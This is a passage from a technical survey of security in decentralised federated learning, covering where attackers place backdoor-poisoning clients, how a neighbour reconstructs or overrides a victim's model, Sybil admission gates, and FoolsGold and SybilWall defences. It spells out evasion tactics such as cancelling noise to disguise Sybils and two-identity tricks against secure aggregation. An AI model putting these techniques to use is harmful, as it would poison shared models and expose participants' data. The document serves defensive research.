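In a line of three clients where each link has a weight of 1/3, an attacker in the middle scores 1/3 after one round because both honest clients give its model that weight. An attacker at one end scores 1/6 because only the middle client receives its model. Over 30 rounds, however, the scores are 10 and 9.5, because the poison has had time to spread from either position. This may partly explain why the gap between central and random positions closed in the earlier backdoor experiments. But the score leaves out honest training, which weakens a backdoor as it spreads. Gabrielli and Tolomei found that a backdoor on a ring survived only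 a limited number of steps from its source, so position can still matter in a long run.

This attacker builds its set one client at a time, always adding the one that raises the score most. It can then swap clients in the set for honest clients outside it, as long as this improves the score. The search needs only the graph and the weights, not trial training runs.

They tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in networks of 50 clients, five of them attackers (10%). All six types of graph averaged roughly four to five links per client, so density explains little of the difference between the types. The table gives the average backdoor accuracy of honest clients' models after 30 rounds, in per cent.

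| Graph | Random positions | Clients with most links | MaxSpAN-FL | BPI with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of ten small, fully linked groups | 38.6 | 37.0 | 42.7 | 44.0 |
| The same groups with more links between them | 41.4 | 39.1 | 46.0 | 45.3 |
| Scale-free | 19.7 | 49.6 | 34.3 | 59.5 |
| Five communities, some clients more popular | 27.2 | 56.0 | 29.7 | 64.7 |
| Core of ten clients and a sparse periphery | 17.0 | 50.4 | 31.9 | 60.6 |
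| Geometric | 32.3 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 48.9 |

The value of a good position depends on the graph. Optimised positions were only 1.1 times as effective as random ones where the clients are nearly interchangeable, as in the first two rows, but 3.6 times as effective in the core-periphery graph. The averages come from five runs each and some are very uncertain, so small differences in the table are unreliable. Position mattered less for an attack that only damaged the models. Optimised positions lowered honest clients' accuracy by about 21 percentage points in every type of graph, and random positions lowered it by 13 to 20 points.

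Gabrielli and Tolomei also retested BALANCE, the defence that rejects models too far from a client's own. They used two of the graphs from its original evaluation, with 20 clients and four attackers. With the attackers in their original positions, the backdoor succeeded 39.2% of the time on a random graph and 16.0% on a ring. Moving the same number of attackers to optimised positions raised these figures to 99.8% and 82.4%. A defence can therefore look strong in a test because the attackers were badly placed.

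### How an attacker would get these positions

In all three studies, the attacker already holds its positions when training begins. Gabrielli and Tolomei also assume that it knows the whole graph and that the graph never changes. The attack can work with less knowledge. In *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, an attacker that could see only 20% of the clients reached 98% backdoor success once training had converged, compared with 99% for one that could see all of them. But it still held the best positions in the part of the graph it could see.

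This assumption is reasonable for an attacker that breaks into existing clients, because it also takes over their links. It is much less reasonable for Sybils, because a new Sybil has no links until other clients accept it. The backdoor paper counts both as ways of obtaining malicious clients. In a system with neighbour selection, the attacker could get its position only through the selection rule, and might lose it in the next round.

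Piaseczny and colleagues came closest to testing this by making clients and links fail after the attacker had chosen its positions. In geometric graphs, their strategies remained the most damaging, but the honest clients' final accuracy under the hopping version rose from 21.9% with few failures to 27.6% with many. In scale-free graphs, random placement gave the lowest final accuracy in three of the four settings. However, the failures were random, and no client chose its neighbours.

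Under random selection, no position stays better than the others for long, so an attacker gains little by choosing one. Selection by similarity is riskier because many clients may keep choosing the same collaborator, making it a hub. An attacker could become a hub by forging its similarity to many clients at once. None of the three studies tests this combination of forged similarity and a hub position, so their effect sizes show how much a position helps an attacker, but not how easily the attacker could get one.

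### What a neighbour can learn

Neighbours receive models as well as send them, so a good position also helps an attacker that wants to learn about other clients' data. Pasquini and colleagues first tested an attacker that follows the protocol and only examines what it receives. It was better at telling whether a particular image was in a neighbour's training data than an ordinary participant in federated learning with a server, who sees only the average of everyone's models. The advantage disappeared once all the clients' models had converged.

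An attacker linked to the victim and to all of the victim's other neighbours can learn far more. A client's new model is the average it made in the previous round plus the effect of training on its own data. This attacker has received every model that went into the average, so it can compute the average and subtract it from the victim's new model to get the victim's own update.

In a one-parameter example, the victim's only neighbours are the attacker and one honest client. In the previous round the victim sent 2, the attacker 4 and the honest client 6, which average to 4. The victim now sends 3.9, and the attacker subtracts 4 to find that the victim's own data changed the parameter by −0.1. Using the same subtraction across a whole model, Pasquini and colleagues reconstructed images from a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 photographs as well as a server could have. Their clients trained on one small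 batch between exchanges, which makes the attack easier. A client that trained for several epochs would reveal only the combined effect of many steps, which should be harder to reverse.

If the attacker doesn't know who the victim's neighbours are, it can try different combinations of the models it received in the previous round and see which average is closest to the victim's new model. Suppose the attacker also received a 9 from a client with no link to the victim. Leaving out the 6 gives an average of 3, which is 0.9 away from the victim's 3.9. Using the 9 in place of the 6 gives 5, and using all four gives 5.25. The correct combination gives 4, which is only 0.1 away. This works because a round of training usually changes a model much less than averaging in the wrong client would. The attacker can identify all of the victim's neighbours this way only if it has links to all of them.

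The same knowledge gives the attacker control over the victim's model. Suppose the victim has 3.9 in the current round, the honest neighbour sends 5, and the attacker wants the average to be 1. The three values must add up to 3, so the attacker sends −5.9. Pasquini and colleagues call this a state-override attack, and under plain averaging it works however many neighbours the victim has. Ideally, the attacker sees the others' models before sending its own, but using those from the previous round gives comparable results. A single well-placed client can therefore do more than many Sybils, unless the victim limits the size of the values it accepts.

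Adding links between honest clients does not solve the privacy problem. With more neighbours, each client's model contains more of other clients' data and reveals less about its own. But the attacker also receives more models and can more easily link to all of a victim's neighbours. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that no graph protects clients from a curious participant better than a server does.

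They also conclude that a participant can learn as much as a curious server could, provided that it can connect to anyone or that the graph is fully connected. They consider free connection realistic because decentralised protocols tend not to restrict whom a client may connect to, although their own experiments used fixed graphs. Limiting the number of links per client may not help much. If the limit is eight, an attacker has just enough links to connect to a victim and the victim's seven other neighbours, and Sybils can divide the links among themselves and pool what they receive. Changing neighbours often is a greater obstacle because the attacker must be connected to the victim for two rounds in a row. If the victim draws five neighbours at random from 100 candidates each round, the chance that it draws a particular attacker in two given consecutive rounds is 1 in 400.

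Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets a client learn the sum of its neighbours' models without seeing any individual model. It normally prevents an attacker with one identity from isolating the victim's model, but an attacker with two identities can defeat it. If the first identity's neighbours are the victim and two other clients, and the second identity's neighbours are only those two clients, the attacker can subtract the second sum from the first to obtain the victim's model. This works whatever cryptography produced the sums, provided the system allows the second identity to compute a sum over one client fewer.

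## Limiting who may join

Many defences depend on counting participants. For example, a client that takes the median of its neighbours' models needs most of those neighbours to be honest. Taking the median and limiting links per client both offer little protection if one party can register as often as it likes. The strongest argument for controlling identity is that it keeps these counts accurate, whatever models the attacker sends.

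### Why a network cannot check identities by itself

Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that only a trusted authority can reliably establish that two identities belong to different parties. A computer on a network can observe the others only through their messages. It can get information about their identities from an authority, its own tests, or other participants.

Without a central authority, two identities can prove they are separate only by doing something together that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the same minute. The weakest honest participant has to be able to pass the test, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can present ρ identities. If a cheap phone needs the full minute to solve one puzzle and the attacker's server is 200 times as fast, the server can pass as 200 phones.

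The tests must also be simultaneous. If a client tests newcomers as they arrive, the attacker can solve one puzzle, register, and start on the next. At one puzzle a minute, even the phone could register 1,440 identities in a day. Douceur notes that a test of storage space could eventually catch this, because the tester can keep asking for pieces of the stored data, but it would tie up most of every participant's disk.

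Relying on other participants to vouch for newcomers does not solve the problem. Suppose a client accepts any identity that five accepted identities vouch for. Attackers who control five accepted identities can vouch for as many more as they like. Attackers can also get honest participants to vouch for their extra identities if those participants run their tests at different times. A single weak attacker can divide 100 honest participants into 20 groups of five and present a different identity to each group in turn. It then has 20 accepted identities, which can vouch for others.

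Douceur concludes that tests work only if everyone has nearly equal resources and the whole system runs its tests at once, which he considers unrealistic at large scale. A network with both phones and servers fails the first condition. Simultaneous tests are still useful, because the attacker's resources limit how many identities it can present.

### Credentials from an authority

The most direct way to limit who may join is to have an authority give each party one credential. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, this is the most commonly cited solution, although Douceur offers no method of ensuring that each party receives only one. This approach suits hospitals because public authorities already license them.

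Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, built a system that only hospitals with a signed credential can join. A hospital shows its licence to an issuer, such as a health ministry, which signs a credential for the hospital's blockchain account. In each round, the hospital uses this account to publish a hash of its model update, a short fingerprint that in practice no other update will match. A program on the blockchain rejects hashes from accounts without a valid credential. A single aggregator then combines the updates that match the accepted hashes, so the hospitals do not choose neighbours.

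Tertulino and colleagues divided 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a model to predict deaths in hospital. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5. They then added ten Sybils that trained on real records with the outcomes reversed. The AUC fell to 0.250 with plain averaging and to 0.186 with the median, but with averaging behind the gate it stayed at 0.873, almost exactly what it was without an attack. Once Sybils made up half of the participants, every tested rule that judged updates by content, including FoolsGold, failed against at least one type of Sybil.

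Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows from the design. Sybils cannot take part if the issuer is honest, its key is safe and the aggregator follows the rules. In the experiments, the program enforced this by rejecting all 15,785 updates that Sybils submitted during training. The same registry could serve a decentralised system, where each honest client would check a candidate's credential before accepting its model, so no one would have to trust an aggregator.

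Tertulino and colleagues do not claim to stop a hospital with a valid credential from poisoning its own updates, but they measured the effect of this attack. When the largest hospital reversed its outcomes, averaging behind the gate scored 0.886 and 0.874 in two runs but 0.480 in a third. When the two largest hospitals did so, the mean score over three runs was 0.411. Replacing the average with a median restored the score to about 0.893 in both cases, so they recommend combining the gate with a robust aggregation rule.

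The median worked because two hospitals out of ten are a minority. A decentralised client, however, would take its median over only a few neighbours. If ten of its 100 candidates are malicious and it draws five at random, most of its neighbours will be malicious in about one round in 150. If it instead selects neighbours by similarity and the attackers imitate it, most of them could be malicious in every round.

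### Payments, puzzles and blockchain fees

A second way to limit who may join is to require a payment or a computing task for each identity. This assumes that the attacker cannot obtain many more identities than an honest participant, which Douceur considers unrealistic. The requirement may still deter an attacker with little to gain.

In TPFed, clients choose their neighbours using similarity codes and rankings posted on a blockchain bulletin board. A client that catches a neighbour with a forged code bans it for a set number of rounds. In *Trust-free Personalized Decentralized Learning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that the attacker must then keep paying transaction fees to register new identities, while an honest client only has to run one check. Their simulations do not test this, since they leave out fees and assume that the bulletin board runs on a fast secondary network, where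 fees are usually low.

A simple calculation shows what the fees might achieve. Suppose the attacker wants *m* forged identities among a victim's neighbours in each of *T* rounds. The victim catches each one the first time it appears and bans it for *B* rounds, after which the attacker can use it again. Assume also that the attacker's identities rank one another highly enough to be selected, and that each appearance needs a newly published code. With a fee of *f* to register and *p* to publish a code, the attacker pays

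C = f · m · min(T, B + 1) + p · m · T

The cost is proportional to the fees and to the number of identities. It also rises with the length of the ban, up to the time left in the training run.

Tertulino and colleagues measured the cost of similar transactions in their hospital system. At the prices they assumed, registering an account costs $2.78 and publishing a hash costs $2.81 on Ethereum's main network. Each costs about 1.4 cents on a rollup, a secondary network that processes transactions and posts compressed records of them to the main one. The table applies these costs to an attack lasting 100 rounds.

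| Forged identities per round | Ban | Registrations | Published codes | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a rollup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 rounds | 55 | 500 | $1,559 | $7.80 |
| 5 | Rest of training | 500 | 500 | $2,796 | $13.98 |
| 50 | 10 rounds | 550 | 5,000 | $15,591 | $77.95 |
| 50 | Rest of training | 5,000 | 5,000 | $27,962 | $139.81 |

An honest client that registers once and publishes a code in every round pays $284 on Ethereum or $1.42 on a rollup. The attacker with five identities pays 5.5 times as much when bans last ten rounds, and 9.8 times as much when they last for the rest of training. Raising all fees by the same factor doesn't change these ratios, but TPFed can raise them by letting clients publish less often. If honest clients publish every tenth round, they pay about $31 each on Ethereum, and the attacker pays 50 to 90 times as much. On a rollup, however, the attack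 still costs less than $15.

These figures assume that the victim always catches the attacker. In TPFed, a caught neighbour has no weight in the average, so the attacker's spending only lets it take places from honest neighbours. An attacker that passes the check is never banned, so it spends the same as an honest client. Each client also keeps its own bans, so an identity that one client has banned can still approach the others.

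A deposit that clients lose when they cheat would be a stronger deterrent, because honest clients would get theirs back. Li and colleagues acknowledge that TPFed has no penalty beyond exclusion. A deposit would require a way to settle accusations, since attackers could accuse honest clients.

### Vouching through a social graph

A third way to limit who may join relies on trust between people. In *SybilLimit*, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues describe two protocols, SybilLimit and their earlier SybilGuard, that use a graph in which each edge represents trust between two people. An attacker can create any number of Sybils and link them to one another, but can link them to honest participants only by persuading real people to trust it. Each link to an honest participant is an attack edge, which here means a trust relationship, not a channel for exchanging models.

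In SybilGuard, each participant traces a path through the graph and accepts a newcomer only if their paths cross. Each participant has a fixed table that determines which edge a path leaves by, depending on the edge it arrived by. Any two paths that cross the same edge in the same direction therefore follow the same course afterwards. If 1,000 Sybils send their paths across one attack edge, the paths merge and differ only in how many steps they have left. Each path can register only one identity with the honest participants along it, so the number of Sybils that can get in through one edge is less than the length of a path.

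In a simulated network of a million honest participants, SybilGuard accepted nearly 2,000 Sybils per attack edge and SybilLimit about ten. In general, SybilLimit accepts on the order of log *n* Sybils per attack edge, where *n* is the number of honest participants. SybilLimit's guarantee holds up to about 100,000 attack edges in the simulated network, and SybilGuard's up to about 15,000. In *Improving Social-Network-based Sybil-resilient Node Admission Control*, Tran, Li and colleagues tightened the bound further for attackers with few attack edges.

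Both of Yu and colleagues' protocols assume that the social network is fast mixing, meaning that the position of a random walk soon becomes almost independent of where it started. A network with a large group of Sybils behind a few attack edges would not mix this fast. Yu and colleagues tested the assumption on data from Friendster, LiveJournal and a database of computer science publications, and found that walks of 10 to 20 steps were usually long enough.

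Neither protocol involves training models or choosing neighbours for training. Their protection depends on attack edges being hard to obtain. Where clients in a decentralised learning system choose neighbours by similarity, a forged code or a copied model may be enough to create an attack edge, so running either protocol on the system's existing graph of neighbour links may not protect it. An attacker could give every Sybil its own links to honest clients, and the number of attack edges would grow with the number of Sybils.

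In the million-participant network, SybilLimit's guarantee holds only up to about one attack edge per ten honest participants. Werthenbach and Pouwelse compared aggregation rules under attacks with one or four attack edges per honest client. With that many attack edges, a bound on Sybils per edge no longer keeps Sybils in the minority.

A system could avoid this by using human trust to decide who may join and similarity only to choose among those admitted. This would limit the number of Sybils, but perhaps not their influence. Suppose an attacker with one attack edge gets ten Sybils into the million-participant network. A client that draws five neighbours at random would select one of them about once in 20,000 rounds, whereas a client that selects by similarity might choose five of them in every round.

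### Reputation earned over time

The fourth gate lets anyone in but gives newcomers little influence until they have behaved well for a while. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to decentralised federated learning. A participant's reputation is α / (α + β), where α measures its good results and β its bad ones. Both start at 1, so a new identity has a reputation of 0.5. In each round, at least three evaluators check whether the participant's update improves accuracy on a public set of test images. Both numbers then shrink by 5%, after which α increases by 1 if most evaluators find an improvement, and β increases by 1 otherwise.

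The node that starts a round selects 100 participants to train, using a score weighted 40% on hardware, 30% on reputation, 20% on spare capacity and 10% on network delay. The system combines their updates into one shared model, giving more weight to participants with higher reputations, and the network votes on whether to accept it. Clients do not choose neighbours for models of their own.

A starting reputation of 0.5 is only a small handicap. In the experiments, established honest participants had reputations above 0.85, so a newcomer's selection score is about 0.1 lower, other things being equal. A newcomer can make up that difference if its machine is idle and the established participant's is just over half busy. If the newcomer is selected and has as much data as an established participant, its update gets 59% as much weight. Participants that often failed saw their reputations fall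 below 0.40, so an attacker with a bad record would do better to discard its identity and start again at 0.5.

Jia and colleagues anticipate this and bar new identities, for their first 100 cycles, from coordinating aggregation or voting on the most important decisions. They do not describe a similar ban on training. Their rule for replacing contacts also gives useful protection against an eclipse by making it hard for new identities to take over other participants' contact lists. When a list is full, a newcomer can replace an existing contact only if its reputation is at least 0.15 higher, so one that starts at 0.5 can replace only contacts at 0.35 or below.

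The test used 1,000 honest participants and 300 Sybils. The network's votes on new models were correct 84.2% of the time, compared with 62.8% when each new identity had to solve a puzzle and 47.6% when votes depended on a fixed stake. But the puzzle took only five seconds, so an attacker could have created all 300 identities in 25 minutes on one processor core. A harder puzzle might have done better. The test measured only votes, not how often Sybils were selected to train.

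An attacker can also behave well until it has a good reputation, and then attack. Yu and colleagues give this as a reason why monitoring past behaviour is often insufficient, and Jia and colleagues leave it as an open problem. Under their formula, five good results in a row raise a newcomer's reputation from 0.5 to 0.87. Noisy evaluations would slow this, and in their experiments the reputations of honest and unreliable participants took about 50 rounds to separate clearly.

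A backdoor attacker may not need to earn a good reputation before it attacks, because its model can improve accuracy on clean images while spreading the backdoor. Jia and colleagues tested a backdoor attack but reported only accuracy on clean images, which does not measure whether the models learned the backdoor.

### What gates cost and what they leave open

All four gates can keep out honest newcomers. A clinic may lack a recognised licence, a phone owner may know nobody in the network, and a fee that deters an attacker may also deter a poor participant. Jia and colleagues found that giving reputation more than 30% of the selection score penalised newcomers too heavily. TPFed fills some neighbour places at random so that newcomers are not shut out, but new Sybils are just as eligible for those places.

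Credentials also bring back an authority, which decentralised learning was partly meant to avoid. Tertulino and colleagues accept that a careless or corrupt issuer could let Sybils in again. Their blockchain makes every authorisation public, which lets members discover the problem but does not prevent it. Tertulino and colleagues also say that ordinary digital certificates would exclude Sybils equally well, and with less overhead, if the members are willing to trust one operator.

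Such an authority has much less power than a central server because it does not need to see models or data. Whether it is acceptable depends on the participants. Hospitals already answer to regulators, but phone owners around the world may have no body they all trust to check their identities. Douceur adds that systems without an official authority often depend on one anyway. For example, a network that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on the organisation that allocates those addresses.

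The most serious objection is that an attacker may need only one admitted client, as in SAND, where the attacker planted a backdoor with a single identity. A credential does make expulsion more effective, since an expelled hospital cannot return under another name, whereas a client banned from TPFed can register again for a few cents on a rollup. But someone must first notice the poisoning, which is difficult with a backdoor.

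## Finding Sybils by how alike their models are

A system that lets anyone join can still look for Sybils afterwards. One attacker's identities usually share an aim and train on the same poisoned data, so their models should change in much the same way. Honest clients' models should vary more because their data differ. Unusually similar models are therefore a sign of Sybils, and they become easier to spot as the attacker adds identities. Unlike the median, a rule that looks for similarity doesn't need an honest majority.

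Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh turned this idea into a defence called FoolsGold in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), and published a revised account as *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (2020). They first showed how few Sybils an attack may need. Ten honest clients each held the MNIST images of a different digit, and the attacker's clients held images of 1s labelled as 7s. The final model classified 35.9% of 1s as 7s with one malicious client, and 96.2% with two. The two Sybils were a small minority of the clients, but they outnumbered the only honest client that had any 1s.

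### How FoolsGold sets each client's weight

FoolsGold runs on the server of an ordinary federated learning system. In each round the server sends every client the same model, and each client returns an update, which is the change its training made. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds to form a history, because a single update may depend on only a few training examples. Suppose a model has two parameters and two Sybils send the updates (3, 1) and (1, 3), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If they swap updates in the next round, both histories are (4, 4) and their similarity is 1.

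The server then computes the cosine similarity s_ij between every pair of histories. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so an attacker can't make two Sybils look different by enlarging one of their updates. The server can give more weight to the parameters that most affect the model's output. In deep networks, the comparison covers only the final layer.

Let v_i be client *i*'s highest similarity to any other client. An honest client may have a high v_i because it resembles the Sybils, for instance if it holds data from the class under attack. FoolsGold uses a pardoning rule to reduce the risk of mistaking such a client for a Sybil. If v_j is greater than v_i, the server multiplies the clients' similarity, s_ij, by v_i / v_j before using it to judge client *i*. Sybils that are equally similar to each other get no reduction.

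The server calculates a score from the similarities that remain:

α_i = 1 − max_j s_ij

It divides all the scores by the largest one, so that at least one client has a score of 1, and then applies

weight_i = κ · (ln(α_i / (1 − α_i)) + 0.5)

with any result below 0 set to 0 and any above 1 set to 1. The parameter κ controls how sharply the rule separates clients. At κ = 1, the value in the experiments, scores below about 0.38 become 0 and scores above about 0.62 become 1. The server multiplies each client's update by its weight before adding it to the model.

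Suppose there are two honest clients, A and B, and two Sybils. The Sybils have a similarity of 0.98 to each other. A has a similarity of 0.7 to both Sybils and 0.2 to B, and B has a similarity of 0.1 to both Sybils.

| Client | Highest similarity | After pardoning | Score | Rescaled score | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Honest B | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
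| Sybil 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Sybil 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

Pardoning lowers client A's similarity to the Sybils from 0.7 to 0.7 × 0.7 / 0.98 = 0.5. Without it, client A's final weight would be zero, the same as the Sybils'.

The last formula matters when there are many Sybils, because even small weights add up. With a weight of 0.02 each, 990 Sybils would have about twice the influence of ten honest clients with full weight. An attack of this size succeeded when Fung and colleagues removed the formula and failed when they kept it.

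FoolsGold also worked against smaller groups of Sybils. In one set of tests, five Sybils tried to make the model confuse two classes of MNIST digits or of face photographs. Fung and colleagues varied the overlap between clients' data from none to complete, and the attack never succeeded on more than about 1% of the targeted images. Even when all honest clients had the same mix of data, random differences in training kept their updates distinguishable, while the poisoned data pushed the Sybils' updates in a common direction.

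FoolsGold did worst against a single malicious client, which has no accomplice sending similar updates. In one such test, on records of network traffic, it mistook an honest client for the attacker's accomplice and penalised it. Fung and colleagues recommend adding a rule that catches single attackers. When they combined FoolsGold with Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several updates instead of keeping one, the combination stopped both a lone attacker and a group of five Sybils in the same run.

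### What changes without a server

FoolsGold relies on a server that sees every client's update. A decentralised client with only one Sybil neighbour has nothing to compare it with.

A client also doesn't know which model each neighbour started from, so it can't work out the neighbour's update. Comparing finished models instead loses a lot of information, because most of a trained model may be common to everyone. Suppose two clients start from (10, 0) and training moves them to (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their updates point in opposite directions and have a similarity of −1, but the finished models have a similarity of 0.98. Werthenbach and Pouwelse considered asking each client to report its starting model. However, a Sybil could invent one to produce whatever apparent update the attacker wanted, and checking the report would require access to the client's private data.

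Decentralisation does reduce the computation needed for the comparison. A server with 1,000 clients has to compare 499,500 pairs of histories, whereas a client with eight neighbours has to compare only 28, plus any pairs that involve more distant clients.

### How SybilWall adapts the method

Werthenbach and Pouwelse built their defence, SybilWall, by making three main changes to FoolsGold. A client trusts its own model, so it leaves that model out of the comparison and gives it the maximum weight in the average. Histories are running totals of whole models instead of updates. Clients also pass on one another's histories, so that each can compare its neighbours with clients further away.

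In every round, a client sends each neighbour its own history and one other from its collection. Each client signs its own history cryptographically, so nobody can alter it along the way. Without signatures, an attacker could edit two honest clients' histories to make them look like Sybils. The history replaces the model in the message, because a neighbour can recover the latest model by subtracting the previous history from the new one. If one parameter has the values 2, 3 and 5 in three rounds, its running totals are 2, 5 and 10, and 10 − 5 gives the current value.

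The client picks the second history at random, weighting each candidate by e^(−λd), where *d* is the number of times clients have passed that history on. With λ = 0.8, as in the experiments, each extra pass multiplies the weight by 0.45. Werthenbach and Pouwelse favour nearby histories because distant Sybils have less influence.

Suppose client P has one Sybil neighbour, X, and P's honest neighbour Q is connected to another Sybil, Y. Once Q passes Y's history to P, P can see that X and Y are almost identical and stop using X's model. P never averages in Y's model, because Y is not its neighbour. Y's history may take a while to reach P. If Q has eight neighbours including P, and knows only their histories, it sends P one of the other seven histories each round, and P has a 95% chance of receiving Y's within 20 rounds.

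### The 2023 tests

Werthenbach and Pouwelse tested SybilWall against their Spread Sybil Poisoning attack, again with 99 honest clients and at most eight links each. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), and the clients' data were strongly non-IID. The attacker either swapped the labels of two classes or planted a backdoor. No client joined, left or changed neighbours during training.

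SybilWall limited label swapping on the two simpler datasets, for which the model had a single layer. The attack did better on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which needed a larger network. Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest that Sybils' histories can differ more when the model has more parameters. On CIFAR-10, label swapping also succeeded more often when clients' data were less alike, because fewer honest clients then had examples of the targeted classes to counter the attack. FoolsGold's reasoning might suggest the opposite result, since honest clients with different data should be easier to tell from Sybils.

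Backdoors were harder to stop. Their success rate rose throughout training on every dataset, although it usually levelled off much later than ordinary accuracy. Werthenbach and Pouwelse propose that clients stop training once accuracy levels off, before the backdoor becomes effective. This would limit the damage in a single training run, but it doesn't suit a system that has to keep learning from new data.

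The Fashion-MNIST experiments compared SybilWall with plain averaging, FoolsGold, Krum, Multi-Krum and the median. With one attack edge per honest client, SybilWall had the highest accuracy under label swapping. With four, FoolsGold resisted the attack equally well, presumably because each client could already compare several Sybils among its own neighbours. Passing histories on is therefore most useful when each client has few Sybil neighbours. SybilWall was the only method consistently among the best, though it did not win every comparison.

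One experiment on MNIST varied the number of attack edges from 0.1 to 2 per honest client. Both attacks worked better with fewer edges, because adding Sybils gave clients more matching histories to find. Werthenbach and Pouwelse take this as evidence that SybilWall removes the incentive to create Sybils, but they acknowledge that it can't stop a single attacker. An attacker that knows about SybilWall would therefore use very few identities, against which the defence offers little protection.

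They tried to close this gap on SVHN by adding a second aggregation rule. Taking the median of the half of models with the best SybilWall scores greatly reduced the attacks' success, as did taking a median weighted by those scores. They also tried excluding the one model that Krum rated most favourable, on the theory that Sybils cluster closely, but this helped less. All three versions lowered accuracy somewhat, and the weighted median lowered it the most.

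### Making Sybils look different

SybilWall's assumption that the attacker can train only one model per round is weak for small models. The single-layer network for MNIST has fewer than 8,000 parameters, so one ordinary computer could train a separate copy for each of a dozen Sybils.

The attacker may not need to train the Sybils' models separately, because it can disguise copies of one model with noise. Fung and colleagues describe a way to do this that leaves the poison intact. Suppose the attacker wants two Sybils to send the update (1, 0). It adds (0, 1) to one update and subtracts it from the other, so the Sybils send (1, 1) and (1, −1). These updates have a similarity of zero but still add up to (2, 0). This works best if the noise affects only parameters that hardly matter to the model. Models trained on MNIST have many such parameters because the edges of MNIST images are almost always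 black.

In their tests, the trick defeated FoolsGold when the comparison covered every parameter, but failed when it covered only the most important 10% or fewer. At about 1%, accuracy began to fall because honest clients also looked like Sybils. SybilWall does not limit its comparison to important parameters, and Werthenbach and Pouwelse say that noise in the unimportant ones might defeat it.

In a decentralised network, the noise cancels only if both Sybils are neighbours of the same victim. A victim with only one Sybil neighbour receives the poison together with all of that Sybil's noise. This doesn't weaken the attack if the noise is confined to parameters that don't matter.

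Sybils can also calculate how similar their own histories are and send poison only when the similarity is below a chosen threshold. In Fung and colleagues' test with two Sybils, FoolsGold caught the attack when the threshold was above 0.27. At a threshold of 0.01 the attack could succeed, but it needed at least ten Sybils for each honest client with data from the targeted class. Without FoolsGold, slightly more than one would have been enough. The attacker also has to guess how many honest clients oppose it. FoolsGold therefore forces the attacker to use more Sybils, but it doesn't prevent the attack where new identities are easy to create.

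An attacker's third option is to abandon identities before their histories expose them. Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold for Sybils that stay in the system, and note that Sybils that leave and rejoin could stop a server from linking their activity.

Honest models are easier to obtain in a decentralised network, which suggests another attack that neither defence was tested against. An attacker could copy an honest client's model and send it under its own identity to a neighbour they share. Signatures wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker would be signing its own history. The two clients would then look like Sybils, and the neighbour might reject both. The attacker could remove one honest client from the average for each identity it lost this way.

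### The hospital experiment

Tertulino and colleagues also tested disguised Sybils in their 2026 experiments on the credential gate. Between two and 15 Sybils joined the ten simulated hospitals in the tenth round of training. The experiments used a version of FoolsGold that compared histories, pardoned honest clients and set weights as described above, but gave every parameter equal importance.

In the first test, the Sybils sent identical random values in place of a trained model. FoolsGold gave them no weight and kept the AUC at 0.888, compared with 0.889 without an attack, whether they made up 17% or 60% of the participants. FoolsGold also worked when the Sybils trained on real records with the outcomes reversed, with an AUC of 0.893 for five Sybils and 0.892 for ten. These Sybils behaved much more like real clients, but they all started from the same model and worked towards the same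 wrong answers.

Each Sybil then added independent noise to the shared values. The noise had size σ relative to those values, so the expected similarity between two Sybils was 1 / (1 + σ²).

| Attack | Sybils | Expected similarity between Sybils | AUC with FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical values | 2 to 15 | 1.00 | 0.888 |
| Noise, σ = 0.1 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.893 |
| Noise, σ = 0.3 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.893 |
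| Noise, σ = 1 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.464 |

At σ = 1, the model did worse than guessing, although only a third of the participants were Sybils. The hospitals were all learning to predict the same thing from similar records, so their updates had a common signal and now looked more alike than the Sybils' did. If the hospitals had a similarity of 0.9 to one another and the Sybils 0.5, their scores would be 0.1 and 0.5, or 0.2 and 1 after rescaling. The last formula would then give every hospital a weight of zero and every Sybil full weight. The experiment went much the same way, with the Sybils' share of the total weight rising from about a third in round 10 to all of it by round 26.

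FoolsGold adds up each client's updates over time, which averages out noise that changes from round to round, but this doesn't help against Sybils, since each can add the same noise every round. Giving more weight to important parameters probably wouldn't have helped either, because the Sybils added noise to all of them.

This experiment is a harsh test because the attacker only wanted to ruin the model, and random values do that just as well with noise added. A backdoor attacker has to keep its changes pointing towards the backdoor, so it can't add as much noise to the parameters that matter. The random values were also far larger than honest updates. A limit on size, which Fung and colleagues had left to other defences, would have reduced their effect. The result is strong evidence that FoolsGold is unsafe on its own, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle disguised backdoors.

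### When clients choose their own neighbours

Neither the hospital experiment nor the SybilWall tests let clients choose their neighbours. Selection by similarity would worsen the problem seen in the hospital experiment. A client that picks neighbours similar to itself will often get neighbours that are similar to one another, and an attacker could then pass for the most independent of them. Selection by dissimilarity, as in DissDL and Morph, should suit this defence better because the honest neighbours it selects have more varied models, but it would also favour Sybils that had disguised themselves with noise.

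SybilWall is harder to use when neighbours change often. It recovers a neighbour's model from two successive histories, so a client can't use a new neighbour's model until the next round. In a system that draws new neighbours every round, clients would have to send their models as well as their histories.

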